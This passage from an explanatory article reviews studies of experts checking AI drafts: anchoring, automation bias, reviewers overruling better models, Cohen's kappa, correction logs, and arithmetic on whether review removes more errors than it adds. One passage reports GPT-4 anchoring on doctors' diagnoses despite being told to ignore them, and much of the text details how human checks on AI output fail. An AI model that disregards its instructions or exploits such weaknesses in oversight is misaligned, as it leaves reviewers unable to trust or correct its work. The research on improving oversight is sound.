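| Write afresh | Highest | A target that owes nothing to the draft | None, if she hasn't seen it |

In *Correct Me If You Can*, a study of English TED talks machine-translated into German, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) found that marking errors took people significantly less effort than correcting them, and that the marks were still usable for fine-tuning. In *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, Andersen and Maalej (2023) include a button for confirming or overwriting a model's output among their ten design patterns, but warn that frequent correcting can distract people from their work.

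The effort a correction takes also changes what reviewers report. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,784 crowdworkers, who each saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse gas figure above each table was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and so knew which were wrong. A random half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they called a figure wrong, while the other half only had to flag it.

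The participants who had to type made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with typing, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

That balance depends on how common errors are. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the scores were wrong, a rate that would be unacceptable in a drafting model. If one draft in twenty is wrong, reviewers have many more chances to spoil a correct draft than to fix a wrong one, although a missed effusion may do far more harm than a needless edit. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that whoever judges a figure never has to replace it. A hospital might find it cheaper to make accepting a draft as much work as correcting it, for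 example by asking reviewers to enter the size of the effusion on every film.

The kind of error mattered much more than the form of the correction. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, nor did whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. These results come from crowdworkers on one task. No group worked without AI figures, so the experiment can't show whether the figures helped or harmed.

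### How strongly a draft pulls

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured it by comparing crowdworkers who saw labels suggested by GPT-4 with others who saw none. The 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccination, with themes such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The crowd chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels when it saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when it did, depending on how the screen presented them.

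The assisted labels also changed what the data seemed to show. The crowd applied one theme, people basing their decisions on data, to 4 of 200 excerpts when unaided and to 19 when shown GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels and avoiding wrong ones, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though its own labels were the same in both comparisons. A hospital risks inflating its drafting model's score in the same way if it compares the drafts with reports that radiologists signed after reading them.

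These themes are open to interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. The presence of an effusion is less a matter of opinion, but experts can still disagree somewhat about whether it is "small" or "moderate".

The reason to accept this risk is that a draft can save time, though it doesn't always. Schroeder and colleagues' participants averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, had 18 volunteers divide videos into segments, half of them with segments already proposed. The proposals cut the time by 35% for 72% of the volunteers.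 In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label emotions in texts when they couldn't see the model's labels, and agreed only slightly less. Huang and colleagues' radiologists, in the hospital study above, saved about 16% of their time. Drafts probably save the most time when producing the answer is laborious and checking it is quick, as when someone has to find the start and end of every event in a video.

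Gutiérrez and colleagues' set-up had two features that may weaken the pull of the AI's suggestions. Volunteers had to watch the whole video before they began, and the proposed segments were read-only, so accepting one meant copying it into the workspace. The study wasn't designed to test either feature, but both are easy to imitate. For example, a reporting program could keep the draft in a side panel until the radiologist moves it into the report.

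### Whether the expert or the model answers first

The obvious way to avoid anchoring is to show reviewers the draft only after they have committed to an answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, then used the model's output as a check. The model found some examples that people had overlooked, including an Italian sentence, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which they should have labelled as evidence about the speaker's diet.

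*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting AI first with consulting it second. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The AI was GPT-4, instructed to give its own analysis and then a table comparing it with the doctor's. The "AI first" group could use it from the start. The "AI second" group first answered with ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted in the case and their answers, read the response, and revised or kept their answers. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale.

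| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the initial answers of the "AI second" group. Both orders scored clearly higher than that. The 3-point difference between them was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, "AI first" scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

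The last row of the table complicates the apparent case for showing the draft first. A doctor who copied the AI's answers without thinking would have scored about as well as anyone in the trial. When the AI is that accurate relative to the doctors, being pulled towards its answers raises their average score. But a reviewer's job is to catch the minority of cases where the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases is a poor measure of that. Even in the "AI second" group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12 after the doctors read the AI's response.

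Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's diagnoses, even though they had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the "AI second" cases, where it had received them, and in 3% of the "AI first" cases, where it had not. A hospital that wants two independent readings should therefore generate the AI draft from the film alone and hide it until the radiologist has recorded her own reading.

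For routine reports, the trial gives no reason to insist that the radiologist always read the film before seeing the draft. But reading first produces an answer that the draft could not have influenced, so the hospital could ask for it on a random sample of films. This would take extra minutes, but the hospital would get independent readings to train on or test against.

### Showing the model's reasons

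*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of the explanation that comes with an AI draft matters. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions with CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The second saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

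Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those shown a list of diagnoses, and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors judge when the model is wrong.

Their figures on wrong advice support only part of that. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, 80% of the answers in the list group matched its first suggestion, compared with 30.4% in the reasoning group and 30.6% in the single-diagnosis group. Radiologists who saw the reasoning therefore followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw hardly any. GPT-4 was also right more often with reasoning (80% of cases) than with a single diagnosis (75%) or the first item on the list (65%). An analysis that adjusted for this still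 favoured the reasoning, but the reasoning made no significant difference in an analysis limited to cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong.

The list format calls for the most caution. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named options treat the list as complete and stop considering a sixth. The case for step-by-step reasoning is weaker, and some of its advantage may come from better answers. If a hospital shows reasons, the most useful ones are probably those the radiologist can check on the film, such as where the model places the top of the fluid.

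### Written guidelines

Two radiologists may disagree about what a film shows or, when they agree on that, about what counts as an error. Guidelines are meant to remove the second kind of disagreement. For the chest X-rays, they might set the height of fluid at which "small" becomes "moderate", list the findings every report must mention, and require radiologists to leave clumsy but accurate sentences alone.

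Vague guidelines make labels hard to interpret. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators labelled sentences that expressed an evaluation, but the guidelines didn't make clear whether implicit evaluations counted. The researchers then struggled to assess the labels because they couldn't tell which words an annotator had reacted to. The paper recommends asking annotators to mark the words that prompted each label.

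People don't always follow clear guidelines. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of labels for opinions about particular features of a product or service, two annotators misread the instructions and assigned a sentiment to every category, even those the sentence didn't mention. Beck and colleagues printed their definitions at the bottom of every screen, but participants still caught only 31% of the errors that depended on those definitions. A few practice cases with known answers would reveal such misreadings before they affect thousands of records.

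Experts can improve the guidelines too, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compares ways of asking them. The guidelines were a codebook of definitions that language models then used to label a large collection of utterances. Accuracy improved most when experts labelled examples and gave their reasons, which took each of them about three hours. Having them check and edit a model's proposed changes to the codebook added little or nothing to what the model achieved alone. A hospital could similarly ask radiologists to explain their decisions on difficult films and have someone else turn the explanations into rules.

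### Double review and Cohen's kappa

Two radiologists can test whether the guidelines work by reviewing the same drafts without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose they each check 100 findings, each calls 10 wrong, and they agree on 90.

| | B calls it right | B calls it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A calls it right** | 85 | 5 |
| **A calls it wrong** | 5 | 5 |

Ninety per cent agreement sounds excellent. But most findings are fine, and two people who approve nearly everything will agree often without looking. If each had picked 10 findings at random, they would both say "right" with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and both say "wrong" with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

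$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.08}{0.18} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the table, 0.44 is a fairer summary than 90% because the radiologists agreed on only 5 of the 15 findings that at least one of them called wrong.

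Kappa also helps detect a reviewer who approves everything. If A calls all 100 findings right and B calls 10 wrong, they still agree on 90, but chance agreement is now $1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.90$, so kappa is zero.

The number needs some care. It depends on how common errors are: if each radiologist had called half the findings wrong and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.8. It is also imprecise in small samples. By a common approximation, the standard error in the first example is

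$$\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n(1-p_e)^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{100 \times 0.0324}} \approx 0.17$$

so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8.

A greater danger is that kappa corrects for agreement due to chance, but not for agreement due to a shared influence. If both radiologists read the same draft first, catch the same 5 of its 10 errors and miss the other 5, their kappa is 1 but half the errors remain. Schroeder and colleagues found that all five people chose the same label for 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked unaided, and for 38% when the software had already highlighted the suggestions. High agreement between people who have seen the same draft is therefore poor evidence that they are right. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, avoided this problem when checking its crowdworkers by having an expert label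 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, while pairs of crowdworkers averaged 0.47.

When two reviewers disagree, an adjudicator has to decide the final answer. *WhoSaidIt* gave this job to an expert, who reviewed the disputed cases under refined guidelines. Ideally, the adjudicator sees both answers without names, so that seniority doesn't influence the decision. If both reviewers make the same mistake, the case never reaches the adjudicator. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A language model adjudicated annotations of clinical trial documents, and experts received its low-confidence decisions and a random sample of the rest.

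### The record to keep

All of this is wasted if the hospital stores only the signed report. A useful record has at least seven parts.

| Part | Example | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The film, and any earlier reports the model received | Nobody can check who was right or train on the case |
| Draft | "Small left pleural effusion" | Edited and accepted drafts look the same |
| Correction | "Moderate left pleural effusion" | There is no target |
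| Reason | "Size wrong" | A dangerous error looks like a change of style |
| Reviewer | A code for the radiologist | Nobody can calculate kappa or find the person who misreads a rule |
| Time spent | 40 seconds, with the film open for 25 | A draft signed unread looks like one that passed a careful check |
| Model version | The version in use that day | Errors of a retired model count against its successor |

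The hospital has to save the draft that the radiologist saw, along with the film and the model version, because regenerating the draft later may produce different text. Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different doctors different assessments of the same case. The hospital should also record which version of the guidelines applied and whether the radiologist saw the draft before reading the film. Gutiérrez and colleagues' published data are a good example, since they include the proposed segments, the annotation guide, the editing actions and the timing of each session. Reviewers can also use detailed logs to find out when people depart from the plan. Everett and colleagues could see from their transcripts that 6 of the 70 doctors hadn't followed the instructions on every case.

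When busy people record a correction, they are most likely to skip the reason, and Beck and colleagues' result suggests that requiring a paragraph for every change would discourage changes. A short menu with "wrong finding", "wrong size or side", "missing finding" and "style only" would let reviewers give the reason in one click. It would also separate errors from rewording, which the word counts in Huang and colleagues' study could not do.

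Review time is the easiest part of the record to over-interpret. Beck and colleagues' participants averaged 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they judged wrongly. A normal reading time therefore doesn't show that a judgement was right, though a very short one can show that the reviewer did no real reading.

Recording how each draft was reviewed matters most for drafts that come back unchanged. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts contain an error, and a radiologist reads 50 drafts and signs the other 50 unread, with 5 errors in each half. In the half she reads, she corrects 4 errors, introduces no new ones, and signs the other 46 drafts unchanged, including 1 that is wrong. All 5 errors in the unread half go through. The log now holds 96 unchanged drafts, 6 of them wrong, an error rate of about 6%. If the hospital also records whether she opened the film and for how long,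 it can separate a group with an error rate of 2% from one with 10%, and train only on the first. The separation won't be perfect, because a film can be open on the screen while the radiologist is on the phone. The hospital can also place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the drafts to check whether she was paying attention.

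## What experiments show about experts who check AI output

A log of corrections can't show how many of the signed drafts were wrong unless somebody knows the right answers. Researchers can know them by planting errors themselves, choosing cases with a settled answer, or waiting to see how a decision turns out. Their experiments have found that experts make two opposite mistakes. Some accept a machine's wrong answer even when the evidence against it is in front of them (automation bias). Others replace a machine's right answer with a worse one.

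### When people could inspect the work

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing work between people and AI. At seven one-day events in 2024, 288 researchers worked in small teams. Each team had a published social science study, its data and its code, and seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up. The organisers already knew of coding errors in these studies.

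The organisers randomly assigned 33 teams to work without AI and 35 to use ChatGPT however they liked. Members of the other 35 teams, which were "AI-led", could not read the article or look at the data and code, and had to put everything through ChatGPT.

| Result | People only | People using ChatGPT | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
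| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the last column is a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026. The finding about people is likely to stay true for longer. Researchers in the AI-led teams had similar qualifications to the others, but they couldn't inspect the files, and most couldn't fix the work when ChatGPT failed. A radiologist who had to approve drafts without seeing the films would be in a similar position.

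The teams that used ChatGPT freely reproduced results about as often as the teams without it, but found fewer major errors, meaning errors that could affect a study's claims. After adjusting for the make-up of the teams, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the difference at about one major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the already known errors they missed. The average team across the whole experiment missed 85% of them. All participants became co-authors however well they did, which may have reduced their effort.

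In later focus groups, members of the AI-assisted teams said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and made the conceptual decisions themselves. They already knew the experiment's results, which may have influenced their accounts. Still, this division of labour would explain why ChatGPT's failures did more damage to the AI-led teams.

Experts may also be the last check on research done by AI agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases, and the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. They knew the questions from their own work, so few people could have been better qualified to judge. But two cases can't show how often such reviewers catch bad work, or whether these reviewers would have accepted a sound result.

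### When experts accepted wrong answers

Radiologists still follow wrong advice even though they can look at the image themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

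| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The drop overstates the harm if the correct suggestions made readers more accurate than they would have been alone. Also, 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate from a product.

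The problem extends beyond mammograms. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for ultrasound specialists, cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI used to detect air around the lung, cites other research in which the most junior readers gained most from AI and inexperienced readers were the most easily misled by it.

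Language models can mislead doctors on written cases too. In a trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Qazi and colleagues showed some physicians wrong advice from ChatGPT-4o. These physicians scored 14 points lower than those who did not see it.

### Whether automation bias is about machines

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to reading such results as evidence about AI. They argue that doctors do worse after wrong advice because it is wrong, and that it would mislead them from any source. A radiologist who signs a model's draft that calls a moderate effusion small might have signed a trainee's draft with the same error. Comparing doctors who saw a machine's wrong advice with doctors who did not can't show whether the source matters, because none of them received the same wrong advice from a person.

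Current definitions leave room for this dispute. The protocol for *Trust or Verify?* describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds the condition that the person disregards contradictory information. Neither definition requires that people trust the machine more than they would trust a colleague, although the word "automation" suggests it. If it makes no difference whether a draft comes from a model or a colleague, a hospital should worry as much about trainees' drafts as about the model's, and teaching radiologists about AI in particular would achieve little.

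Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the comparison needed to address the objection. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review the grade on a student's exercise. Each teacher saw five answers, a list marking each one correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion appeared to come from a colleague or an AI system.

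They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the exercise deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved a 2. In both versions, a teacher could work out the fair grade from the list.

The "grading fairness gap" is the absolute difference between the teacher's grade and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who changed it to the fair grade had a gap of 0.

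| Suggested grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The last column adjusts for differences between teachers, such as age, education and subject. The AI label widened the gap for the harsh grade by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. It made no significant difference for the lenient grade.

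The objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu explains most of this effect. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended an average of 1.38 points away from the fair one, more than four fifths of the gap among teachers who thought an AI had given it. The objection can't explain the rest, because the student's work and the wrong grade were the same and only the stated source differed. Many of these teachers showed automation bias if the term means accepting a machine's answer against visible evidence, though many accepted a colleague's answer in the same way. If the term means deferring more because the source is a machine, the effect was about 0.3 of a point on a ten-point scale, and it appeared only when the machine's grade was too harsh.

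Even the 1.38 may not all come from the wrong suggestion. No group graded the exercise without an AI suggestion, and a teacher working alone might have given it 7. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a further experiment that includes a group with no suggestion and another that receives an explanation alongside the AI's grade.

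The confidence interval for lenient grades includes effects as large as the one for harsh grades, in either direction, so the result doesn't show that teachers treat lenient AI and lenient colleagues alike. The difference in the AI label's effect between harsh and lenient grades is better supported, because Goulas and colleagues found it to be significant when they analysed both together.

The researchers attribute the harsh result to teachers deferring to an AI they saw as competent and responsible. In their analysis, perceived ability statistically accounts for about 73% of the effect. But teachers rated the human grader's ability above the AI's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying a decision they had already made.

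The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support choosing a hospital's keenest AI users as its reviewers. The teachers answered a short survey about one exercise, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. They might have been more careful if a real student's grade had depended on their answers, or less careful if they had had sixty exercises to check.

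### Judging first, and warning reviewers

Experts who judge a case before seeing a suggestion should be less likely to anchor on it, whatever its source. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change theirs.

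All participants were told at the start that the system was 96% accurate. It was actually right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. Their accuracy also fell, from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten.

In the first block, the AI got 9 of the 10 answers right, but participants' final accuracy was only 81%. They changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, and would have done better to accept every answer from the AI. In the later blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than people working without it. Schlicker and colleagues know this from the initial answers of the group that judged first, whose unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the experiment. Some physicians in this group classified a recording correctly, then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

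Judging first didn't protect them. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the reverse. But this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because the gap of 12 or 13 points could well be chance. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

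A loss of confidence may explain this. People in the group that judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard the 96% figure took disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

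In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, to give participants another sign that something was wrong. The confusing pictures may therefore have contributed to the low scores in that block, along with the wrong advice. The task was also artificial, since a doctor would normally have the patient in the room.

Other evidence is more favourable to judging first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. In Everett and colleagues' trial, described in the previous section, the order made no significant difference to overall scores. These findings are compatible, because judging first gives a reviewer an answer that the machine has not influenced,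 but she must still decide which answer to keep when the two disagree.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's second trial, which tested a way of helping with that choice. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI received six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy. The researchers calculated that rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

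Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning, and the group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues present the warnings as a behavioural nudge, a small change in presentation that steers people towards more careful decisions. But the traffic light also adds new evidence about the case, in effect a second opinion from three other models.

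The traffic light's value depends on whether the models behind it can detect errors that ChatGPT makes. They may have detected planted errors more easily than they would detect the mistakes language models make on their own, some of which they could share. If all of the models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which is worse than no light. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so there were far more errors to catch than there would be in ordinary use. Physicians also saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

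Clinicians in the chest X-ray study knew that the system was generally unreliable but followed its wrong advice anyway. The comparison still suggests that a rating for each case may help a reviewer more than a general warning, because it at least directs her attention instead of leaving her to guess which outputs to distrust.

### Overruling a better machine

Reviewers can also do harm by distrusting a machine that is better than they are. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) followed 697 applications to a non-profit organisation that sends graduates to teach in deprived rural schools in Ghana. Applicants wrote six short essays, and the organisation's evaluators graded each from 1 to 5 against detailed criteria. Applicants with at least 18 points in total could attend an in-person assessment, where different assessors decided who got an offer without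 knowing any of the essay grades.

The researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three routes. In the first, a person graded the essays. In the second, a person entered a grade, saw GPT-4's grade, and then entered a final one. In the third, only GPT-4's grade counted. The table below starts with the rates for human grading and adds the adjusted differences estimated by Awuah and colleagues to get the rates for the other two routes.

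| Share of applicants who | People only | People with GPT-4 | GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the required score | 59% | 65% | 89% |
| Attended the assessment | 28% | 33% | 47% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 26% | 38% |
| Accepted it | 15% | 17% | 26% |

Using GPT-4 alone raised the share of applicants hired by 10.9 percentage points. Showing GPT-4's grades to evaluators raised the share by 1.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two effects was significant. Evaluators took 13% to 17% longer on each essay when they had AI assistance.

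GPT-4 let more people through than the evaluators did, but that does not fully explain the result, because the extra candidates were not weaker. By the figures above, about 73% of the people who attended on the human route received an offer, compared with about 81% on the GPT-4 route. Candidates in GPT-4's top 50 were also more likely to get an offer than those in the evaluators' top 50. The experiment ends at hiring, so it does not show whether GPT-4 chose better teachers.

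Assistance failed because evaluators rarely accepted it. Their first grade differed from GPT-4's for most essays, and in 81% of those cases their final grade differed too. They changed their grade 62% of the time when GPT-4's was lower, but only 23% of the time when it was higher. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study were also more willing to accept severity from a machine than from a colleague. The similarity may be a coincidence, because a grade higher than a generous grader's is more likely to be a mistake, and evaluators may have had good reason to give a lower one.

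Suspicion of AI-written essays can account for only a small part of the overriding, though Awuah and colleagues think that applicants' use of AI had a central role. A detection program classified about 45% of the essays as AI-written, and evaluators gave these lower grades relative to GPT-4's, although the criteria didn't mention AI use. But evaluators also overrode GPT-4 in about 77% of disagreements about the essays that the program did not classify as AI-written.

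Evaluators had little reason to defer to GPT-4. Two people who graded the same essay independently agreed only 44% of the time, so an evaluator who saw a different grade from GPT-4 could reasonably treat it as one more opinion. The researchers later found that GPT-4's grades predicted success at the assessment better than human grades did. Overriding them was therefore unwarranted in hindsight, but nothing on the screen showed evaluators this when they decided.

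Doctors have also failed to benefit from a model that scored higher than they did. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, by contrast, doctors who used AI scored nearly as high as the AI alone.

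Sometimes one reviewer accounts for much of the loss. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, a trial of AI for detecting a dangerously narrowed heart valve, one of five cardiologists had low accuracy without AI and did not improve with it. The other four improved from 0.866 to 0.894, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers excluded the fifth cardiologist after seeing the results, so the improvement is less dependable than it looks. But the case shows why a hospital should examine reviewers individually before concluding that a drafting tool doesn't help.

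In an essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by the physicians' trade magazine Medical Economics, some doctors go further and argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. Awuah and colleagues' results fit that claim, as does the first block of the heart-sound experiment. The later blocks show the risk of acting on it. Someone who removed the physicians because the AI was 90% accurate would have had nobody to correct it when it was wrong every time. The physicians still got more than half of those cases right.

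### What separates success from failure

Reviewers need to be able to examine the evidence, which the AI-led replication teams could not do. But evidence alone is not enough, since the Greek teachers had a marked list of answers beside the wrong grade. Skill is not enough either, since the physicians in the heart-sound experiment could classify the recordings better than the failing AI but lost part of that advantage once they saw its answers. When they disagreed with the AI about a recording, they had no way to tell whether they or the AI had made the mistake.

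Reviewers probably do better when they can recognise the right answer on seeing it. A doctor who has missed a diagnosis can check a suggested one against the patient's symptoms, and may find that it explains something she couldn't. That could be why the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study adopted so many of their AI's suggestions. An evaluator who scored an essay 3 and sees that GPT-4 scored it 4 has nothing comparable to check the score against, even if GPT-4 gives reasons.

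The drafts a radiologist reviews contain both sorts of statement. If a draft calls an effusion "small" and the hospital's guidelines define "small" by the height of the fluid, she can check the word in seconds by measuring. If the draft describes a faint shadow as "probably old scarring", she may have only her own opinion to judge it by. Her review should be more dependable for the effusion than for the shadow, though an earlier film would give her something to check the shadow against.

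How often the AI is wrong may matter as much as how it is wrong, and most of the experiments used error rates far from those in practice. In the conditions where experts did worst, between 30% and 100% of the advice was deliberately wrong. A radiologist who sees one bad draft in twenty has less reason to stay alert, and long reliance on good drafts may weaken her skill. On the other hand, she knows her job and uses the same model every day, so she can learn its tendencies, which nobody can do from forty recordings.

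Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is a poor remedy, because they accept fewer wrong drafts but also change more right ones. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are wrong, and a radiologist responds to a general warning by rewriting 20 drafts that she would otherwise have signed. If she can't tell which ones are wrong, she will rewrite about 2 wrong drafts and put 18 right ones at risk. If a good warning system picks the 20 instead, and they include 8 of the 10 wrong ones, she reaches four times as many errors with the same effort and puts only 12 right drafts at risk.

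## Measuring whether review improves the output

Review improves a set of drafts if it removes more errors than it adds. Three rates determine whether it does. The draft error rate $e$ is the share of drafts that are wrong. The detection rate $d$ is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer puts right, and the false-correction rate $f$ is the share of right drafts that she makes wrong. The errors left after review are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

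$$e_{\text{after}} = e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

A wrong draft that she changes into a different wrong text counts as missed. Review helps if $e_{\text{after}}$ is smaller than $e$, which means that $ed$ must be larger than $(1-e)f$. Solving for $e$ gives the break-even point:

$$e > \frac{f}{d+f}$$

### Ten thousand findings

Suppose the hospital's model drafts 10,000 findings and gets 5% wrong. The hospital then replaces it with a model that gets 1% wrong, and the radiologists, who now seldom see a mistake, pay less attention.

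| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 50% |
| False-correction rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong drafts | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts put right | 350 | 50 |
| Right drafts made wrong | 95 | 99 |
| **Wrong after review** | **245** | **149** |
| Break-even draft error rate | 1.4% | 2.0% |

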